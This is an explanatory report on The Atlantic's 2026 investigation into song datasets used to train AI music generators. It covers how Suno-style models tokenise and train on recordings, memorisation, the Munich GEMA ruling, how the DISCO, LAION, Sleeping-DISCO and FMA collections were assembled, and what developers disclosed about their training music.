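# The Atlantic's 2026 investigation into the songs used to train AI music generators

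## How AI music generators learn from recordings

In June 2026 The Atlantic, an American magazine, published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner into four large collections of songs that circulate among AI developers, along with a free tool for searching them by artist. The Atlantic's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* explained that companies that sell AI music keep their training recordings secret. The investigation was news because of this secrecy, and because musicians had little way of learning whether developers had access to their songs. What a listing in these collections means for a musician depends on how developers use recordings to build a music generator.

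### What the generators do

An AI music generator produces a finished audio track from a text description, lyrics or a sample. Suno and Udio are the two leading services for whole songs. Sag's *Competition from AI music, Country Girls Make Do* described both, as of October 2025, as platforms that turn a text prompt into a full song with lyrics, vocals and artwork.

The Munich Regional Court described Suno in more detail in LG München I (2026), its judgment of 31 July 2026 in a suit by GEMA, the German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. A user enters lyrics or describes a song, picks a style and a title, and can also upload a sample recording or choose the singer's gender. Within seconds Suno returns two recordings, which the user can play, share or download. A free account allows ten songs a day, and a subscription of $10 a month allows 500.

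Google's Lyria models also make music from prompts. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists a 2025 Lyria system among those that generate audio faster than it plays or stream it live. Stability AI's Stable Audio has a narrower range. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes its third version as a generator of instrumental music and sound effects up to 6 minutes 20 seconds long. Users can also have the model replace a marked passage in a recording or continue a short recording past its end. Stability AI reports that it trained this version on licensed and Creative Commons audio.

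### From recordings to tokens

Suno and Udio launched their generators without technical reports, as Modrzejewski and colleagues note. Much of what outsiders know about Suno's training therefore comes from the undisputed facts set out by LG München I. Those facts concern versions 3.5 and 4 of the model, and Suno announced version 6 in September 2026 and said it would retire the earlier ones. The steps below use the example of an invented three-minute song, "Low Tide", which a songwriter uploads to YouTube.

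The first step is to collect recordings. Suno collected millions of complete recordings in the United States. It needed complete recordings because excerpts do not show how a piece develops over several minutes. It took the songs at issue in Munich from YouTube by stream ripping, or saving a permanent file from a service meant only for streaming. To do this, it bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher, which hides the changing address where YouTube stores a media file. A developer using this method would now have "Low Tide" saved as an ordinary audio file.

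The training data for an AI music generator consists of recordings and accompanying text. The model needs the text to learn how words like "folk" or "melancholy" relate to sound. Suno gathered information such as each recording's title, genre and lyrics (metadata) from websites that offered it openly. It joined each recording to its metadata in what the court calls a bundle. Good descriptions of music are scarce, and according to Modrzejewski and colleagues, some developers have language models write them.

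Suno then converted and formatted the files, computed spectrograms (charts of which frequencies sound at which moment), and divided the material into one set for training and others for checking and testing. It also kept backups. A developer may therefore have made several copies of "Low Tide" before training began. This matters legally because the right to make copies belongs to the copyright owner.

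An audio file holds tens of thousands of measurements for every second of sound, too many for most models to handle directly. Software cuts the signal into slices of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and represents the sound of each slice with numbers called audio tokens. According to the Munich court, a token captures properties such as loudness, timbre, brightness and whether a voice is present. The software deliberately discards some detail by rounding each slice to the nearest entry in a fixed table.

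Modrzejewski and colleagues work through the arithmetic for MusicGen, an open model from Meta:

- The software takes 32,000 measurements per second and cuts them into slices of 640, which gives 50 slices per second, each 20 milliseconds long.
- Every slice gets four tokens, each chosen from a table of 2,048 entries. The first is a rough match for the sound, the second encodes what the first missed, and the remaining two refine the result further.
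- That makes 50 × 4 = 200 tokens per second. "Low Tide" becomes a string of 36,000 numbers.
- Picking one entry out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so the tokens need 200 × 11 = 2,200 bits per second. The same signal as uncompressed 16-bit audio would need 512,000.

A decoder, trained alongside the software that makes the tokens, turns them back into sound that is recognisable but a little coarser than the original. Suno's figures may differ from MusicGen's.

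### What training changes

The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. Training runs the data through the model over many cycles and adjusts the parameters slightly each time, which takes billions of calculations. Suno's system contains two kinds of model, a transformer and a diffusion model, which are trained on different tasks.

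A transformer predicts the next token. It receives the text and all the tokens so far, and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. During training the right answer is available, since the recording itself supplies the next token, and the penalty for a whole song is

L = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens, text)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that at some point in the chorus of "Low Tide" the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.02. The penalty there is about 3.91. The training software works out which way to move each parameter to bring the penalty down, and moves it a tiny amount, so that next time the probability might be 0.021 and the penalty 3.86. Then another song moves the same parameters, perhaps partly back again. After millions of songs, most of what remains of "Low Tide" is what it has in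 common with other songs: how long a folk ballad waits before the voice enters, say, or which chord tends to follow which.

To make new music, the transformer makes the same kind of prediction as in training, but with no right answer to compare against. The system picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, which is one reason the same prompt can yield different songs.

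A diffusion model removes noise. In training, software takes a real recording, usually in compressed form, and mixes in a known amount of random noise:

noisy version = α × clean version + σ × noise

with α and σ setting the proportions. The model has to estimate the noise, and its penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the noise actually added. To generate, the system starts from noise, subtracts part of what the model estimates to be noise, and goes round again until music is left. The text prompt steers every round. Stable Audio 3 belongs to this family and uses no tokens: its encoder turns each second of stereo sound into about eleven lists of 256 numbers, and the model works on those.

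Many recent systems combine the two approaches. In the published designs that Modrzejewski and colleagues describe, a transformer generates a coarse plan of the song and a diffusion model adds the acoustic detail. The Munich court did not specify how Suno's two models work together.

### Why a song can outlast its file

The finished model contains no audio files as such, which LG München I records among the basic facts. If a developer deleted "Low Tide" from every disk, the model would work exactly as before, because deleting the file would not reverse the adjustments the song caused.

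Suno argued in court that the model's parameters hold only generalised patterns, that they have too little room for even 1% of the training data, and that tokens lose too much detail for anyone to rebuild a stretch of the original recording exactly. Even if all of this is true, the model could still have memorised some songs. The size argument rules out a complete archive, but one per cent of a million recordings is still ten thousand. Tokens lose mostly fine acoustic detail, so a listener can still recognise the melody. Suno also asked, reasonably, why the six songs in the suit should be among those memorised.

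Memorisation occurs when a model's parameters store a specific training example so that the model can reproduce all or part of it. This can happen because better guesses lower the penalty however the model arrives at them. General patterns are enough to predict most of a song. But if the words of "Low Tide" always come with one melody, the adjustments keep pushing in the same direction, and the model can learn to produce that melody when given those words. This is especially likely if the training data contain several copies of the song. Regurgitation is output that reproduces a training example exactly or closely. A memorised song can go unnoticed for years if nobody enters a prompt that makes the model reproduce it.

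*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes an experiment showing that whether a model reproduces its training data can depend on the prompt. The model generates a stem, a single instrument or voice track, to fit other audio that the user supplies. One output matched a stem from the training data. When the researchers ran the model eight more times with the same accompanying audio and different random starting points, it reproduced the stem every time, compared with none of eight runs without the accompanying audio. The researchers' explanation is that the training data included this exact accompaniment. This is a single case, and the audit found few such reproductions overall, but it means that a few outputs that don't match the training data are weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing.

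Developers can also suppress regurgitation without removing memorised content from the model. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a method that steers a diffusion model away from memorised content during generation and leaves its parameters unchanged.

In the Munich case, GEMA and Suno disagreed about what "memorisation" and "regurgitation" mean. GEMA used both terms roughly as above. Suno wanted to reserve "regurgitation" for exact copies and called outputs that only resemble a training song "memorisation effects", which it argued prove nothing about what the model's parameters contain. Under Suno's definition, a recognisable chorus with two notes changed would not count as regurgitation. The court found that the model had memorised the songs in the suit, but its judgment is not yet final.

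### Two copyrights, three claims

A recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and words, and usually belongs first to the songwriter. The other covers the sound recording, meaning one particular recorded performance, and often belongs to a record company. If a second singer records "Low Tide", the composition stays the same, but the new recording has its own copyright.

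Copying an audio file for training copies both the composition and the recording. An output may copy only one of them. A generator that sings the chorus of "Low Tide" in a new voice over new drums has reproduced the composition, even if none of the original performance is audible. GEMA sued over compositions, while American record companies sued Suno and Udio over recordings in June 2024.

A song's presence in a dataset does not prove that a company trained on it or that a generator reproduces it, but press coverage of The Atlantic's investigation often failed to separate these claims. A dataset is a collection prepared for training or research, and a company may download all of it, part of it or none. Yet Washenko (2026), in Engadget's *Investigation by The Atlantic reveals many millions of songs used for AI*, reported that many millions of songs had gone into AI training, and Mixmag used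 the similar headline *Artists can now check whether their music has been used to train*. The Atlantic had warned users of an earlier search tool for videos that AI companies might leave out some of the listed videos when they build their products, a warning reprinted in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025). A song missing from the datasets may still have been used, because developers have other sources, as Electronic Groove's *The Atlantic expands AI Watchdog with music dataset search tool* pointed out.

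Reisner opens with a pair of ice dancers who competed in November 2025 to an AI-generated song. It contained several recognisable lines from "You Get What You Give", a 1998 hit by the New Radicals, set to arena rock. Two of the four collections list the original. Listeners can hear the reproduced lines, but training on the song is an inference, which The Atlantic called likely without identifying the generator. Even if the inference is right, the developer could have taken the song from somewhere other than these collections. The user may also have caused the resemblance by typing in existing lyrics or uploading a recording as a sample.

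Direct evidence of training has to come from the developer, through disclosures, internal files or statements in court. A guest on the public radio station WPLN thought most musicians' claims would fail for lack of such evidence, because getting it requires nearly unlimited resources and someone able to audit the company from inside. The six songs in the Munich case are an exception, because the court, LG München I, recorded as fact that Suno's training dataset contained them.

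## How the four song collections were made, 2009 to 2025

Of the four collections that The Atlantic made searchable, only the dataset drawn from the Free Music Archive (FMA) includes recordings. The other three are tables of song details and web links, and their users have to download the audio separately. The table below adds a fifth collection, DISCO-10M, because LAION, the German non-profit behind the largest of the four, based its collection on DISCO-10M's method.

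| Collection | Released | Makers | Contents | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMA dataset | 2017 | Researchers in Lausanne and Singapore | MP3 recordings and metadata | 106,574 tracks | For the audio, whichever licence each artist chose |
| DISCO-10M (forerunner) | June 2023 | Researchers at ETH Zurich | Spotify and YouTube links | 15,296,232 videos for about 2.6 million songs | CC BY 4.0 (allows commercial use) |
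| LAION-DISCO-12M | November 2024 | LAION | YouTube links | 12,648,485 tracks | Apache 2.0 (allows commercial use) |
| Sleeping-DISCO-9M | June 2025 | Sleeping AI and partners | Song details from Genius, YouTube links | 8,768,103 clips | CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 (bars commercial use) |
| Anonymous list | Unknown | Unknown | Spotify and YouTube links | About 100,000 tracks | None known |

### Music that artists had released for free

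The Free Music Archive is a website of legal downloads that WFMU, a radio station in New Jersey, started in 2009. Curators picked the music, and the artists agreed to let anyone download it. The 2009 date comes from *How did 3 datasets quietly scrape millions of songs for AI training?*, by the music-business newsletter STVDIO. *FMA*, by Defferrard, Benzi and colleagues (2016), who later turned the site into a dataset, gives November 2008 as the site's creation date, perhaps because the first tracks went up before the site opened to the public.

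The researchers wanted a large shared collection for testing software that analyses music, especially software that recognises genres. The most widely used test collection at the time had 1,000 clips, some of them repeated, distorted or mislabelled. Bigger collections existed, but record companies' copyrights made it hard to share the audio. The FMA's permissive licences avoided that problem.

The team copied the site's catalogue on 1 April 2017. Track numbers ran to 155,320, but only 109,727 led to a valid track, and the rest probably belonged to deleted tracks. The team lost 537 of the valid tracks to technical problems, such as files that would not download, and removed 2,616 more because their licences did not allow redistribution. That left 106,574 tracks by 16,341 artists, a total of 343 days of music.

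Experimental, electronic and rock music dominate this collection, and Defferrard and colleagues note that it has no mainstream music and few commercially successful artists. The stars The Atlantic named, such as Taylor Swift and the Beatles, therefore almost certainly come from the link lists.

Artists on the site chose among several Creative Commons licences. Each is a standard permission to copy and share a work, with some of these conditions attached:

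- **BY:** users must credit the artist.
- **NC:** users may not use the work commercially.
- **SA:** anyone who shares an altered version must put it under the same licence.
- **ND:** nobody may share an altered version.

Suppose the singer of "Low Tide", the invented song from the previous section, had put it on the site under BY-NC-ND. A hobbyist could play it in a free podcast with credit. An advertiser would need separate permission, and so would anyone publishing a remix. About nine-tenths of the music in the FMA dataset, measured by playing time, carries the NC condition, and more than two-fifths carries ND.

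Defferrard, Benzi and colleagues (2017) say on the download page that they hold no copyright in the audio, distribute it under each artist's licence, and intend the dataset for research. Cheyenne Hohman, the archive's director at the time, welcomed the dataset and wrote that artists who use Creative Commons make their music available for education and research as well as for listening. But Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared* pointed out that artists chose these licences well before companies began selling AI music generators. Google and Stability AI have since trained models on music from the dataset, and STVDIO considers it an open question whether such training breaks the licence terms.

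The FMA dataset includes a recording of every track it lists, but how much of each recording a developer used depends on the version. The full version has complete tracks, averaging a little over four and a half minutes. A smaller version has a 30-second clip from the middle of each track, and researchers still use it. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) describes experiments on about 883 hours of these clips. The paper also describes the music as being under "a Creative Commons license", though there is more than one, and a developer who relied on that description could easily miss the NC and ND conditions.

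### Matching Spotify songs to YouTube videos

Before DISCO-10M, datasets with more than about a hundred thousand tracks usually didn't include the audio itself. Some provided only measurements of the sound, which limited what researchers could learn, and others provided links to the audio. Defferrard and colleagues saw links as one way to respect copyright, since users get the audio from the original distributor, but warned that the linked files could change or vanish at any time.

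In 2023 a team at ETH Zurich took the link approach much further. Lanzendörfer, Funke and colleagues (2023), in *DISCO-10M*, argued that companies trained their best music models on private data, and that outside researchers needed something comparable. They built their list between January and June 2023 in four steps:

1. They started with 18 well-known artists, including Metallica, Miles Davis and Johann Sebastian Bach. From there they followed Spotify's "Fans also like" suggestions until they had about 400,000 artists.
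2. For each artist they took up to ten of the songs most popular with American listeners, about 2.5 million songs in all.
3. They searched YouTube for each song and kept up to 20 results. This gave 46.8 million pairs of a song and a video.
4. They discarded pairs that differed too much in length, wording or sound, which left 15.3 million.

The length test shows how forgiving these filters were. The team scored each pair as

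length similarity = 1 − |song length − video length| / (the longer of the two)

and kept pairs that scored above 0.25. "Low Tide" lasts three minutes. A ten-minute video that plays it in a loop scores 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 and passes. An hour-long loop scores 0.05 and fails. The test mainly removes things like films, live news broadcasts and versions that run for hours.

For the wording test, software turned the search phrase, the video's title and its description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. A pair passed if either the title or the description scored above 0.65. In one of the paper's examples, the wrong video passed. A search for "Lead Me" by Eddie Neblett found the lyric video for another of his songs, "Reset", with a title score of 0.663, and the artist's name accounts for most of the overlap.

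The sound test might still have caught that pair. It compared the 30-second Spotify preview with the YouTube video's audio, again using embeddings, and required a score above 0.4. The team had to download previews and videos in bulk to run the test, although its published dataset contains only links, metadata and embeddings. The team reports that it did not keep the raw data.

The result has about six videos for every song. Some are duplicates, and some may be related to the song without being the original recording. Lanzendörfer and colleagues thought these videos were still useful, and the duplicates give users a replacement when a link stops working. But the researchers don't guarantee that every match is correct. They made a smaller list of 200,000 pairs, using stricter tests of title and sound, for work that needs better matches.

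The dataset's CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone use it commercially if they give credit, but the authors "strongly advise" using it for research only. Neither the licence nor the advice affects the copyright in the songs, which the authors do not own. They did not notify the artists, but offered to remove entries on request. They defended publishing the list by arguing that if a few researchers could build it in months with public tools, private companies probably held similar collections, and artists should know that.

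### From artist to related artist

LAION is best known for the image dataset behind Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. According to a note in The Atlantic's search tool, quoted in CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026), LAION's funders include Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, and Emad Mostaque, who co-founded and used to run Stability AI. On 17 November 2024, LAION (2024) announced LAION-DISCO-12M, which it presented as an improvement on DISCO-10M.

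The main change was to skip Spotify. The ETH team had taken song details from Spotify and searched for the audio on another service, which in LAION's view caused "a significant number of wrong matches". LAION took both from YouTube Music, where the entry for a song already has its title, artist, album and video. This removed the need to match songs across services, and with it this source of error.

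LAION's software moved from artist to artist much as the ETH team's had. It opened the page of each artist on a starting list, noted everyone under "Fans might also like", then opened their pages, and continued until it found no new names. It could reach other artists only through these suggestions, so if none of the pages listed the singer of "Low Tide", it would never find her, however many songs she had released.

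The choice of starting artists therefore greatly affects how many artists and songs the search finds. When LAION started from the 18 artists in the DISCO-10M paper, the search on YouTube Music ended after finding 90,007 artists and 5,399,389 songs. LAION then compiled a starting list of 45,218 artists from national charts and genre playlists, and the search found 250,516 artists and 12,648,485 songs, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page.

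LAION also collected all the songs it could find on each artist's page, whereas the ETH team had stopped at ten. LAION's collection averages about 50 songs per artist, but some musicians have far more. CDM reported that the Berlin musician Hainbach found 151 of his songs in it.

These are counts of entries, and one song can have several entries. A sample of the table on the Hugging Face page lists "Last Night", a 1961 instrumental by the Mar-Keys, five times: once from an album, once in a remastered version, twice from compilations and once as a remix. A developer who downloaded everything would have several near-identical copies, and a model trained on them would be more likely to memorise the tune.

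Each entry gives the song's title, artists, album, length and number of plays, and whether the lyrics are explicit. It has no lyrics, genre or description of the sound. A developer could use the list to find audio for a music generator, but would need to get most of the accompanying text elsewhere.

LAION released the list for research and named several uses, including software that identifies a song from a short clip and audio generation. It chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which is common for software and allows commercial use. In the same announcement, it wrote that it would "strongly advise AGAINST using the datasets in industrial settings", and it advised still more strongly against using them unaltered to make finished products. As with DISCO-10M, the licence does not enforce this advice. The licence covers only LAION's table, because LAION neither owns nor distributes the recordings.

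LAION called its list the largest open music dataset. DISCO-10M had more links, 15.3 million, but they led to versions of only about 2.6 million songs.

### Nine million song pages from Genius

Sleeping-DISCO-9M was built expressly for training music generators. Ahmed, Radonjic and Rabby (2025) argued in *Sleeping-DISCO 9M*, dated 18 June 2025, that researchers lacked an open dataset of the popular songs people listen to. Tawsif Ahmed led the project under the name Sleeping AI, and his co-authors came from Wyndl Labs and the L3S research centre. The group had ties to LAION, whose *News & releases* page lists Andrej Radonjic among the creators of a later LAION video dataset.

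The team first collected text from Genius, a website with lyrics and notes explaining them. Over a couple of months, the team's software got past the site's protection against automated visitors, went through the entire site, and saved the details on each song page, including artist, album, year and genre. The result covers 648,118 artists and 169 languages. Users can search it by artist, genre or year, so it is easier to choose songs for training from it than from LAION's list.

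STVDIO describes the collection as "hyper-curated" to capture popular songs. The paper makes a similar claim and names stars such as Shakira and Maroon 5. But it describes no step that selected songs for popularity, and a copy of all of Genius also includes many obscure musicians. A song's inclusion in this dataset is therefore weak evidence that it is popular.

The public version leaves out the lyrics and Genius's notes on them. Ahmed and colleagues explain that Genius reserves the exclusive rights to this material, and say they will share it with academic researchers who show that they need it for their research. Anyone can instead download an embedding of each song's lyrics. The embeddings indicate roughly which songs have similar words, but a developer can't simply read the words from them. This limits the public version as training data for a singing generator, though a developer could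 still collect the lyrics from Genius, as the team did.

The public version contains no recordings either. The paper's comparison of datasets lists "yes" under audio for the collection, but its ethics statement describes the collection as "entirely a metadata and hyperlink dataset".

Sleeping-DISCO-9M's licence, CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, is stricter than those of the two earlier lists. It bars commercial use, and Ahmed and colleagues say that nobody else may make derivatives of the dataset. CDM concluded that companies building AI products from these databases violate the datasets' own licences as well as misusing the music. The claim about licences is reasonable for Sleeping-DISCO-9M but does not hold for LAION's list, whose licence permits commercial use.

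### When the link leads to another song

Sleeping-DISCO-9M took song details from Genius and videos from YouTube, so its team had to match songs to videos, a problem LAION had avoided. The team searched YouTube for each song, used embeddings to find the video with the closest name, and then compared titles and descriptions to check that the video was relevant. Unlike the ETH team, it does not report comparing any audio.

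Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the method with four matches. Judging by the titles, two of them are wrong:

| Song searched for | Video found | Similarity | Same song? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwin Mentoor, "Messing With My Head" | Ashwin Mentoor, "Ghost Of Me" (Matt Terry cover) | 0.78 | No |
| OAG, "Biru" | OAG, "Biru" | 0.77 | Yes |
| namesbliss, "Wife Riddim" | namesbliss, "wife riddim" | 0.75 | Yes |
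| O2xGen, "Jjsnn" | JJ72, "Oxygen" | 0.51 | No |

A stricter cut-off would remove the JJ72 video. But the wrong video for Ashwin Mentoor has the highest score of the four, so any cut-off that removed it would also remove both correct matches. Most of that video's score probably comes from the artist's name, as with Eddie Neblett in DISCO-10M.

Four examples are too few to show how common such errors are among nine million entries, and the paper gives no error rate, but there is some reason to expect many. The paper reports 8,956,887 songs with lyrics and 8,768,103 audio clips. If the clips belong to those same songs, the search found a video for about 98% of them, including songs by very obscure artists. YouTube may well have the right video for most of these, but a search engine usually returns something even when the right video does not exist, and the team's check would not always detect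 the mismatch.

In the Mentoor example, the entry lists "Messing With My Head", but the link leads to Mentoor's performance of "Ghost Of Me". A developer who followed the link would download "Ghost Of Me", and "Messing With My Head" would be in the training data only if it came from somewhere else. The people who wrote "Ghost Of Me" would have their composition copied even though its title isn't in that entry.

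### Counting tracks and hours

The paper on Sleeping-DISCO-9M also compares the playing time of the different lists, and these figures are unreliable. It gives LAION's list 632,424.25 hours. That is exactly what 12,648,485 tracks come to if every one lasts three minutes:

12,648,485 × 3 ÷ 60 = 632,424.25

The same calculation gives the paper's figure for DISCO-10M, 764,811.6 hours for 15,296,232 videos. Ahmed and colleagues evidently multiplied the number of tracks by a typical song length of three minutes instead of adding up the actual lengths. Lanzendörfer and colleagues had published their own total for DISCO-10M, about 1,062,604 hours, or 4.2 minutes per video, so Ahmed and colleagues' estimate is 28% lower. The later paper's 444,450 hours for Sleeping-DISCO-9M itself also come to almost exactly three minutes per clip.

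The Atlantic's figure for LAION's list looks more realistic. CDM quotes the magazine's search tool as listing 12,320,916 tracks and 91 years of music, or about 3.9 minutes per track. At three minutes per track, LAION's full list would last only about 72 years. LAION's table gives the length of every track, so anyone can calculate the total directly.

The track counts for this list also differ. LAION reports 12,648,485 tracks, while The Atlantic's search tool lists 12,320,916, which is 327,569 (about 2.6%) fewer. The reason is unclear. The Atlantic may have removed duplicates or entries with missing information, or used a slightly different copy of the table. An artist who finds nothing in the search tool could still be in LAION's original list.

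### The anonymous list

Far less is known about the fourth collection. The Atlantic says it has more than 100,000 tracks and is one of the three lists that link to YouTube or Spotify. STVDIO adds that it links to both services and focuses on popular songs, and that developers shared it in forums. STVDIO calls it the "Private Pointer", which seems to be the newsletter's own label rather than a published name.

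Two published datasets partly resemble the anonymous list, but neither matches it. Music4All, from 2020, has 109,269 tracks and combines audio from YouTube with information from Spotify, but it contains 30-second audio clips instead of links, and its makers are known. The stricter version of DISCO-10M pairs Spotify songs with YouTube videos, but it has 200,000 entries and also comes from a named team. The available descriptions are not detailed enough to show whether the anonymous list is an extract from one of these datasets or from a larger list, or whether someone compiled it independently.

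STVDIO calls the list "a black-market training document" made to build unlicensed music models. That may be right, but the list's purpose is uncertain because no licence or statement of purpose has come to light and, according to STVDIO, nobody knows who made it. A musician who finds their song on the list therefore has no one to ask to remove it.

It is the only one of the four with unknown origins. The paper on Sleeping-DISCO-9M names its authors and describes how they built the dataset, although Music Business Worldwide reported that only the FMA dataset and LAION's list had publicly documented origins.

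### How much developers used the lists

The four collections have been available for years, and The Atlantic reports thousands of downloads. But someone who downloads a link list gets only a table and still has to fetch millions of audio files before training on them. STVDIO says commercial users widely downloaded LAION's list but offers no evidence of who they were.

The earlier lists may not have mattered much. Ahmed and colleagues write that researchers "poorly adopted" both DISCO-10M and LAION-DISCO-12M, and that most serious papers on large music generators used privately owned music or data their authors had scraped themselves. They say the lists' limited metadata was to blame, because it made the lists undesirable for most practical purposes.

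The three authors were promoting a rival dataset, so they had an interest in making the older ones look inadequate. They also don't say how many papers they had in mind. Their judgment concerns research published up to mid-2025, so it can't show what companies did in private. Still, they worked in this field, and their explanation makes sense because the older lists had neither lyrics nor descriptions of the sound.

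According to Ahmed and colleagues, large developers scraped lyrics and song details from websites, used them to collect audio from YouTube and elsewhere, and kept the resulting datasets private. Ahmed and colleagues cite Jukebox, a music generator that OpenAI released in 2020, whose private dataset had 1.2 million songs.

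## What AI companies had disclosed about their training music before June 2026

Before The Atlantic's investigation, most public information about the music behind AI generators came from the developers' research papers, court filings and product announcements, which varied greatly in detail. In 2023, Google's researchers specified which dataset they had used for each part of an experimental generator. In 2026, Google described the training material for a commercial generator only as "audio data" in its documentation.

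### OpenAI's scraped songs

Jukebox, the generator that OpenAI released in 2020, is the earliest case. Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Jukebox* that they had "scraped" (automatically copied from websites) 1.2 million songs, half of them in English. The lyrics and metadata came from LyricWiki, a lyrics website. The metadata included each song's artist, album, genre and year, along with common moods and playlist keywords. When describing the dataset, the researchers did not name a source for the audio or mention a licence.

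OpenAI attached the artist's name to each song during training, so that users could ask for music in that artist's style, including the singing style. A musician whose name was available as a label could reasonably infer that OpenAI had trained on their songs. Musicians can infer less from later products. Suno told an American court in 2024 that it had designed its generator not to process requests that name an artist, and Google says that its Lyria 3 model takes a creator's name only as "broad inspiration".

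### Google's 44 million clips

In *MuLan*, Google researchers Huang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) described a model trained on 44 million music recordings. The model measures how well a piece of music fits a piece of text, such as the playlist title "Salsa for broken hearts". It doesn't generate music itself, but Google later built it into a generator.

The team started with 50 million "internet music videos" and took a 30-second clip from each soundtrack, beginning at the 30-second mark. Software then discarded every clip that was less than half music, leaving about 44 million. For the text, the team collected the videos' titles, tags, descriptions and comments, plus the titles of 171 million playlists that linked to them. Huang and colleagues do not name the website in their account of this process, but it is probably YouTube, which Google owns and which has all of these features.

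If the songwriter of "Low Tide", the invented three-minute song from the earlier sections, had uploaded it in time, the dataset might have contained the 30 seconds from 0:30 to 1:00, but not the rest.

This matters when comparing MuLan with other datasets. The paper gives the total as nearly 370,000 hours, or about 42 years of continuous music:

370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 44,000,000 clips ≈ 30 seconds per clip

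The 44 million recordings in MuLan's dataset average about 30 seconds each. Their total playing time is about a sixth of the roughly 250 years that 44 million three-minute songs would last. LAION's link list has fewer than a third as many entries, but its playing time is more than twice as long, at 91 years according to The Atlantic's search tool.

### Which parts of MusicLM learned from the Free Music Archive

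Google's first well-known text-to-music generator followed in January 2023. Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *MusicLM*, reported that they had used the FMA dataset, so a musician who finds a song there has some reason to think that Google trained on it. But MusicLM has several parts, which learned from different music:

| Part of MusicLM | What it does | Training music |
|---|---|---|
| SoundStream | Turns audio into tokens and tokens back into audio | FMA dataset |
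| w2v-BERT | Supplies a second, coarser set of tokens that helps keep long passages coherent | FMA dataset |
| MuLan | Connects the user's text with music | The 44 million clips described above |
| Three generating stages | Predict the tokens of a new piece | Five million clips, 280,000 hours |

SoundStream represents each second of sound with 600 tokens and w2v-BERT with 25. The Google team trained both on FMA recordings and then froze them, so later training did not change their parameters. The team trained the generating stages, which are transformers, and what it calls the "tokenizers" on the five million clips. The tokenizers are probably the tables that round the output of w2v-BERT and MuLan to the nearest token.

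The FMA recordings mainly taught MusicLM how to represent sound. It learned to compose from other music, whose source Agostinelli and colleagues do not give. Even the full version of the FMA dataset lasts only about 8,200 hours, 3% of the amount used to train the generating stages. Google used the dataset to build MusicLM, but it would be a stretch to say that MusicLM learned to write songs from it. The team does not mention selecting recordings by licence, so the training data may well have included some whose artists had ruled out commercial use.

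MusicLM describes five million "audio clips," but they average 3 minutes 22 seconds, about the length of a song, so they seem to be whole songs. MuLan, the other Google paper, does nearly the reverse, calling half-minute excerpts "music recordings" in its abstract.

### Stability AI's selection by licence

Stability AI was much more specific about the FMA music it used. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Audio Open*, described a model for sound effects and short pieces of music, which the company trained only on Creative Commons recordings and released for anyone to download. The training data had two sources:

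| Source | Recordings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Freesound, a site for sharing sounds | 472,618 | 6,330 |
| Free Music Archive | 13,874 | 970 |

FMA tracks make up less than 3% of the recordings but 13% of the playing time, because the Freesound recordings average only 48 seconds.

Of the FMA tracks, 8,967 had a CC BY licence, which requires credit, and 4,907 had CC0, which waives the artist's rights as far as the law allows. Stability AI used no tracks with non-commercial or no-derivatives conditions, which ruled out most of the FMA dataset because non-commercial licences are so common there.

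People sometimes upload music that they don't own, so the licence listed on a website can be wrong. The team compared the FMA tracks' metadata with a large database of commercial music, and people reviewed the possible matches. For Freesound, software picked out recordings with at least 30 seconds of likely music, and a content-detection company checked them. Most of the recordings the team then removed were field recordings with commercial music in the background. The paper says these checks ensured that the data contained no "copyrighted" music, but that wording is loose because a song under CC BY is still under copyright.

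The team also published the credits that the licences require, which gave musicians something close to a list of the recordings used. That list is better evidence than a match in the FMA dataset, because Stability AI used only a small part of the archive and may not have worked from the 2017 dataset at all. Evans and colleagues name the archive as their source, and a sample text description in the paper gives a track's year as 2021, four years after the researchers in Lausanne copied the catalogue. The sample may be made up, but recordings by a musician who joined the site after 2017 could still be in Stability AI's data.

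The company's newer model does not appear to use FMA music. According to Evans and colleagues, the larger versions of Stable Audio 3, from May 2026, trained on 806,284 files licensed from AudioSparx, a music library, and on the same 472,618 Freesound recordings as before. Their list of training data does not mention FMA. They also say Stable Audio 2.5 trained on AudioSparx, so a claim that Stability AI trained on FMA needs to specify the model.

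### What Suno and Udio told the courts

Suno and Udio had published no comparable papers. They made their fullest early statements on 1 August 2024, in their answers to the record companies' lawsuits.

Suno (2024) wrote in a court filing that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the ...". In the same sentence, Suno said that it respected paywalls, password protections and similar barriers, and that it collected text descriptions in the same way, though news reports often leave this part out. Suno put the number of recordings at "tens of millions" and said that they "presumably" included some belonging to the record companies. Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, also wrote in a blog post about the lawsuit that Suno trained on medium- and high-quality music from the open internet.

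For most musicians, this statement is more informative about Suno than a match in a dataset. If "Low Tide" was on an open website in decent quality, Suno probably trained on it, whether or not any of the four collections lists it. But Suno's lawyers were generalising and gave no list of songs, so the statement can't confirm that Suno trained on a particular recording. They also didn't specify which barriers Suno counted. Two years later, the Munich court found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher.

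Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024), filed under the name of the company that runs the service, closely follows Suno's answer but discloses less. Udio said it had trained on "many recordings", which again "presumably" included the record companies' own. Its description of the training data does not include the number of recordings or their source.

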